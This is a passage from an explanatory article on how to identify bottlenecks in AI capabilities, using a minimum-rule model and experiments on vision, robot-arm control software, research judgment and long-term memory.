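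Easing one bottleneck can also make another component the limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that hard-to-automate tasks could constrain OpenAI's progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power could matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### How to recognise a real bottleneck

The most direct test is to raise one component, hold the others fixed, and see whether overall performance jumps. Suppose a system scores 20, 50 and 80 on three abilities and the minimum rule holds. Raising the 20 to 80 lifts the overall score from 20 to 50, because the next-weakest ability now sets the limit. Raising either of the other two instead leaves the overall score at 20.

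Researchers have run a few experiments that come close to testing whether a limiting component holds back a real system. Khoja and Hiscott describe an intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the problems as text descriptions instead of images, which put them above most people. The models could evidently reason well enough to earn the higher scores, but their vision held them back on the image version.

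Another experiment gave GPT-6.2 Astra better software for controlling a pair of robot arms, which had to stand three bottles upright. With the same model and the same limit on calls to it, successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Each version had only ten attempts, but the drop in time is large.

A failure to improve is harder to interpret. If the three abilities score 20, 20 and 80, raising either of the weak ones alone does nothing, although both are limiting. This may have happened in InnovationEval, where giving the agent the idea did not close the gap. That result could mean that ideas don't matter much, or that ideas and execution were both too weak. To distinguish these explanations, Epoch AI would have to improve execution alone and then both together. If only the combined change produced a large gain, both were bottlenecks.

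The same approach could test research judgment. The human researchers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could choose the experiments and decide when to drop a hypothesis, while the agent did everything else under the original budget. Graders would then review the papers without knowing which ones had received this help. If they accepted the papers that had, judgment was the limiting component. If they rejected them, something else was also too weak, perhaps the writing, which both of the study's graders found very hard to follow.

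Testing whether long-term memory is a bottleneck requires running the same model with and without durable memory on projects that last weeks or months, because notes and long context can hide the weakness on short tasks. A plain average predicts that durable memory would improve success on the long projects slightly, while a strict bottleneck rule predicts a large improvement, so the size of the gain would show which rule is closer.

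Even a clear jump would measure only how much a weakness limits a system today, not how long the weakness will last. That has varied widely so far. A change to the test software was enough to let a model keep its reasoning between moves, but the score for long-term storage was zero in 2023 and still zero in 2025.
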